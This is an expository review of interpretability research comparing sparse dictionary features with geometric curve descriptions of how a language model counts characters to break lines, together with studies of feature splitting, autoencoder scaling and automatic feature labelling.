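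These mistakes are hard to correct with probes alone. A probe's failure looks the same whether the model lacks the quantity, stores it on a different token, or arranges it in a shape the probe can't read.

A crosscoder learns from unlabelled activity, so the researchers didn't have to make any of these choices in advance. The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt had separate features for the position in the line and the width of the previous line, with the width features active on the newline. But it was still hard to tell what each feature did, because dozens were vaguely about newlines and wrapped text, and reading examples of each didn't make the differences obvious.

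The features' roles became clear only on synthetic text with known character counts and line widths. In ordinary text, for example, the early-break features look like generic newline features, so a researcher might ignore them.

Gurnee and colleagues think they probably could not have understood the model this clearly without the features. Their judgement is about one project, and a team that had started with better probes might have done well. T-Tech and Todd's team later found count curves in open models using probes and averages, but by then they knew from the Haiku study what to look for.

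### Two descriptions of one object

Sparse features and geometry give very different descriptions of the same calculation. A boundary head, for example, compares the character count with the line width. The feature description is a table of weights, one for each pair of a count feature and a width feature. Ten features of each kind would give 100 entries per head, or 300 for three heads. Usually only two or three features of each kind are active at once, so a single attention score might involve four to nine entries. Geometrically, the count and the width each lie on a curve, and each head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a certain offset.

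Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the first description a "complexity tax". The table may be accurate, but a reader could study it for a long time without noticing that its entries follow one simple rule. Gurnee and colleagues still consider any true and understandable description a considerable achievement, especially since dictionary learning can produce one automatically.

After finding the first boundary head, the researchers also predicted from the geometry that there were more, which would not have been obvious from a list of feature weights.

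But geometry did not help equally with every step:

| Step | Feature description | What the geometry adds |
|---|---|---|
| Counting characters | Ten overlapping ranges | A reason why several heads must share the work |
| Sensing the edge | Many pairs of count and width features | One turn of a curve for each head |
| Checking whether the next word fits | Break predictors and suppressors | A separating plane, which leaves out words of several tokens |
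| Working out that element 13 is aluminum | Features for the meaning and the planned word | Nothing so far |

The researchers could draw a count curve because a short program can label every token with its count. Labelling is much harder for a concept with no agreed scale, such as how formal a text is, and a researcher who chose the wrong scale could average together things that the model represents separately. Even with a known variable, the approach took the researchers a lot of time, and they call their success "an existence proof more than a general recipe".

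### Are the ten features natural units?

A curve has no obvious places to divide it, so a dictionary could split the counts from 1 to 150 into ten ranges, or into seven or thirty, and reconstruct the curve tolerably well each time. If the division were arbitrary, we would learn more from the features about the dictionary than about Haiku.

Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes. All three had count features with very similar ranges, which gradually widened along the line. The similarities between the decoder directions were also fairly consistent, with the same ringing. They call this division of the line "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line fixes it. A dictionary for an evenly spaced circle could shift all its ranges by the same amount without any loss, but a line of text has a definite beginning, which leaves less freedom.

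Features don't always repeat so well across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points, across several models, layers and sizes. Stable features, which reappeared from run to run, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. But they fell within low-dimensional subspaces that were reproducible, so different runs seemed to divide the same subspaces in different ways.

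By that standard, Haiku's count features look stable. Comparing several dictionaries of the same size, trained from different starting points, would test this more directly than comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

Other evidence suggests that there is no single natural way to divide the counts into features. Gurnee and colleagues show three features that all respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45. One is active whatever the line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active on lines that are about to end. Researchers use the term *feature splitting* when a dictionary has several features that divide up the cases we might expect one feature to cover.

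The split matters for the claim that features and curves are equivalent. To draw the count curve, the researchers averaged over lines of every width, which removes any difference between a count of 30 on a narrow line and a count of 30 on a wide one. The features retain some of that difference. If the difference is large, a surface with two coordinates, count and width, would describe the representation better than a curve. Drawing a separate curve for each of the 28 widths in the synthetic data would show how far apart the curves lie.

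### Could a dictionary divide a curve forever?

Splitting could be a more general problem, because a larger dictionary might use most of its extra features to divide common curves more finely, and so miss rarer concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examined this possibility in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

The simplest example is a circle. Four features, pointing right, left, up and down, can rebuild every point on it exactly. But training also penalizes the total activity of a dictionary's features. For a point halfway between right and up, the two activities add up to 1.41, while a fifth feature pointing straight at that point would need an activity of only 1. Adding features therefore keeps reducing the penalty, and in the experiment the benefit levelled off only after dozens had been added.

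To see what this could do to a large dictionary, suppose that the *i*th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*), and that the most common one is a curve whose loss falls as *n*^−*β* when it has *n* features. Every other concept needs just one feature. Adding a feature to the curve then saves about *βn*^−(1+*β*), while adding the *i*th concept saves *i*^−(1+*α*), in the same units. The best dictionary stops adding concepts when the two savings are equal, at

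*i* = (*n*^(1+*β*)/*β*)^(1/(1+*α*)).

With *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.05 and 100 million features, this gives about 2.9 million concepts. The other 97 million features go to one curve. Michaud and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation, where a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

They did not establish that real dictionaries behave like this, and their own experiments give a reason to doubt it. When all the points lay at the same distance from the origin, some shapes could absorb thousands of features. When the distance varied, as it probably does in real networks, the benefit stopped after about two features per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. They also examined public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. If these dictionaries divided shapes very finely, many features should have nearly identical directions, but they found few that did. In some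 dictionaries, 10 to 100 features had a near-duplicate, and in the one dictionary they investigated more closely, the duplicates were never active.

Two features per dimension would give 12 for Haiku's six-dimensional count subspace, but the closeness to its actual ten is probably a coincidence. A feature that pointed along one axis of a rippled curve would be active on several separate stretches of the line, whereas each of Haiku's ten features is active over a single range. Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how ripples would affect their argument.

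Gurnee and colleagues reply that the worry doesn't seem to apply to counting, because dictionaries of three different sizes divided the curve in the same way. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't keep dividing the curve into more and more features, though it can't rule out that happening at sizes beyond those tested. Their search also favoured features whose average activity varied a lot with the count, so it could have missed a very narrow feature that was active on only a few tokens.

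### What dictionaries do to curves in open models

Bhalla's team tested how well sparse autoencoders represent curves in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five kinds of autoencoder at layer 19 on 500 million tokens, with 8 or 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. They analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For concepts such as age, temperature, colour and days of the week, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance.

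The explained variance kept rising with more features, well beyond the number of dimensions that each curve occupied. A dictionary that represented a three-dimensional curve compactly would need only about three features. To represent years, most dictionaries used some features for the last digit, which were active at ten-year intervals, and others for the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this fragmentation explains why changing one feature often has unreliable effects. Each point on a curve corresponds to a particular combination of feature activities, so raising one alone can push the vector off the curve. The same should apply to Haiku. Strengthening only the feature for counts of 45 to 65 would not produce Haiku's normal pattern at a count of 55, because the neighbouring features would keep their old values. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping average vectors,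 so their interventions are more direct evidence for the role of the count subspace than for the role of any one feature.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied whole layers instead of individual concepts, using 844 public dictionaries that covered all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, it measured how quickly the reconstruction error fell as dictionaries grew, and compared this rate with the shape of the layer's activity. In the larger model, a measure of curvature explained 93 percent of the variation in this rate between layers. For blocks of layers left out of the fit, geometry predicted the rates better than formulas based on depth alone.

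Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial shapes in which they could vary the two separately. The table shows how much of the variation each explained among shapes with at least seven dimensions of their own.

| | Number of dimensions alone | Curvature alone |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly error falls as the dictionary grows | 82% | 9% |
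| Error left in the largest dictionary | 23% | 51% |

One proposed explanation for the leftover error is that a few active features can only represent points in a flat region, while a curved shape bends away from it. This may cause the slight kinks in Haiku's reconstructed count curve.

Neither study adds much to what we know about counting. Bhalla and colleagues studied word meanings at layer 19 of Llama, long after layer 5, where probes read the count best. The artificial shapes in *The Geometric Wall* had at least four intrinsic dimensions, whereas a count has one. The closest evidence from open models is still T-Tech's finding of hill-shaped features for position in the line. These look more orderly than the features for years, perhaps because a count has no digits or decades for a dictionary to pick out.

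### Finding curves without naming the variable

If software could group features into curves automatically, researchers would not need to guess the variable first. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features with similar decoder directions failed for colours, days and temperature. It might still work for Haiku's counts, since neighbouring count features have similar directions.

They had more success by looking at which features are active together. Their method uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Each feature *i* has a value *s*ᵢ of 1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and the probability of a whole pattern is proportional to

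exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ),

where the first sum covers every pair. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how common a feature is. *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and close to zero if they have no direct connection. Both strong attraction and strong exclusion can be signs of a shared curve. Two count features with neighbouring ranges often overlap, for example, while the features for the start and end of a long line should never be active at once.

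In Llama, this method recovered groups of features for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. The comparison between ways of grouping features used only three features for each of three concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround. A feature that belongs to several concepts can blur the groups.

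Dooms and Gauderis changed the dictionary itself in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). They look for groups of units that interact when the autoencoder rebuilds its input, and they can identify these groups from the trained weights without collecting statistics on new text. Some groups formed smooth curved surfaces, but most concepts they examined were close to simple directions.

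*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes features that come in groups, each covering a small subspace. On artificial curves and surfaces, ordinary dictionaries used separate features for different regions of each shape, while a single group of four directions covered the whole shape. Researchers would want something close to this for character counts, although four directions would be too few to hold all of Haiku's six-dimensional curve.

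Finding a curve doesn't settle whether the network treats it as one object. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that individual features are the basic units. Its experiments ignore the features' directions and plot only their activities. Twelve features for the months, among others, still produced a regular shape, which must have come entirely from how their activities vary together.

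Haiku's ten count features would pass the same test, because features with overlapping ranges trace a curve whatever their decoder directions are. But unrelated directions would have similarities close to zero, while the similarities between Haiku's decoders ring, falling below zero as the features get further apart and then rising again. The boundary heads also depend on how the count directions are arranged, because they have to rotate the whole curve at once. The arrangement of the directions and how later heads use them are therefore better reasons to treat the count as a single object than the existence of a curve.

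### Why automatic labels miss position

Even with a perfect method for grouping features, researchers would still have to work out what each group means. For large dictionaries, they usually have another language model read passages where a feature is active and write a short description.

Researchers at T-Tech compared such descriptions with the measured activity of position features in open models. The descriptions often sounded plausible but matched the features' behaviour only partly, and they left out how the features track position. The researchers needed the activity curves to see how the features do this.

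Features that track position are hard to label from examples. A feature that peaks around character 62 of a line may be active on unrelated words, such as "river" in one passage and "therefore" in another, and the excerpt may not include the previous newline. Even if it does, the labelling model would have to count the characters in each example and find that the totals agree. It is more likely to label the feature by something visible, such as the topic or the punctuation.

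A good label also doesn't prove that the network uses a feature. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review a finding that dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests even when their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. They reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers have changed it and measured the effect on the model's behaviour.

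Gurnee and colleagues think that AI agents could produce better labels by investigating features instead of just reading examples. For linebreaking, an agent could wrap the same passage at several widths, plot a feature's activity against the character count, the line width and the characters remaining, and see which fits best. It would still have to come up with those three candidates. For a position feature, there are few candidates and a program can check each one, but few of the features a model uses to work out that element 13 is aluminum would be so easy to test.
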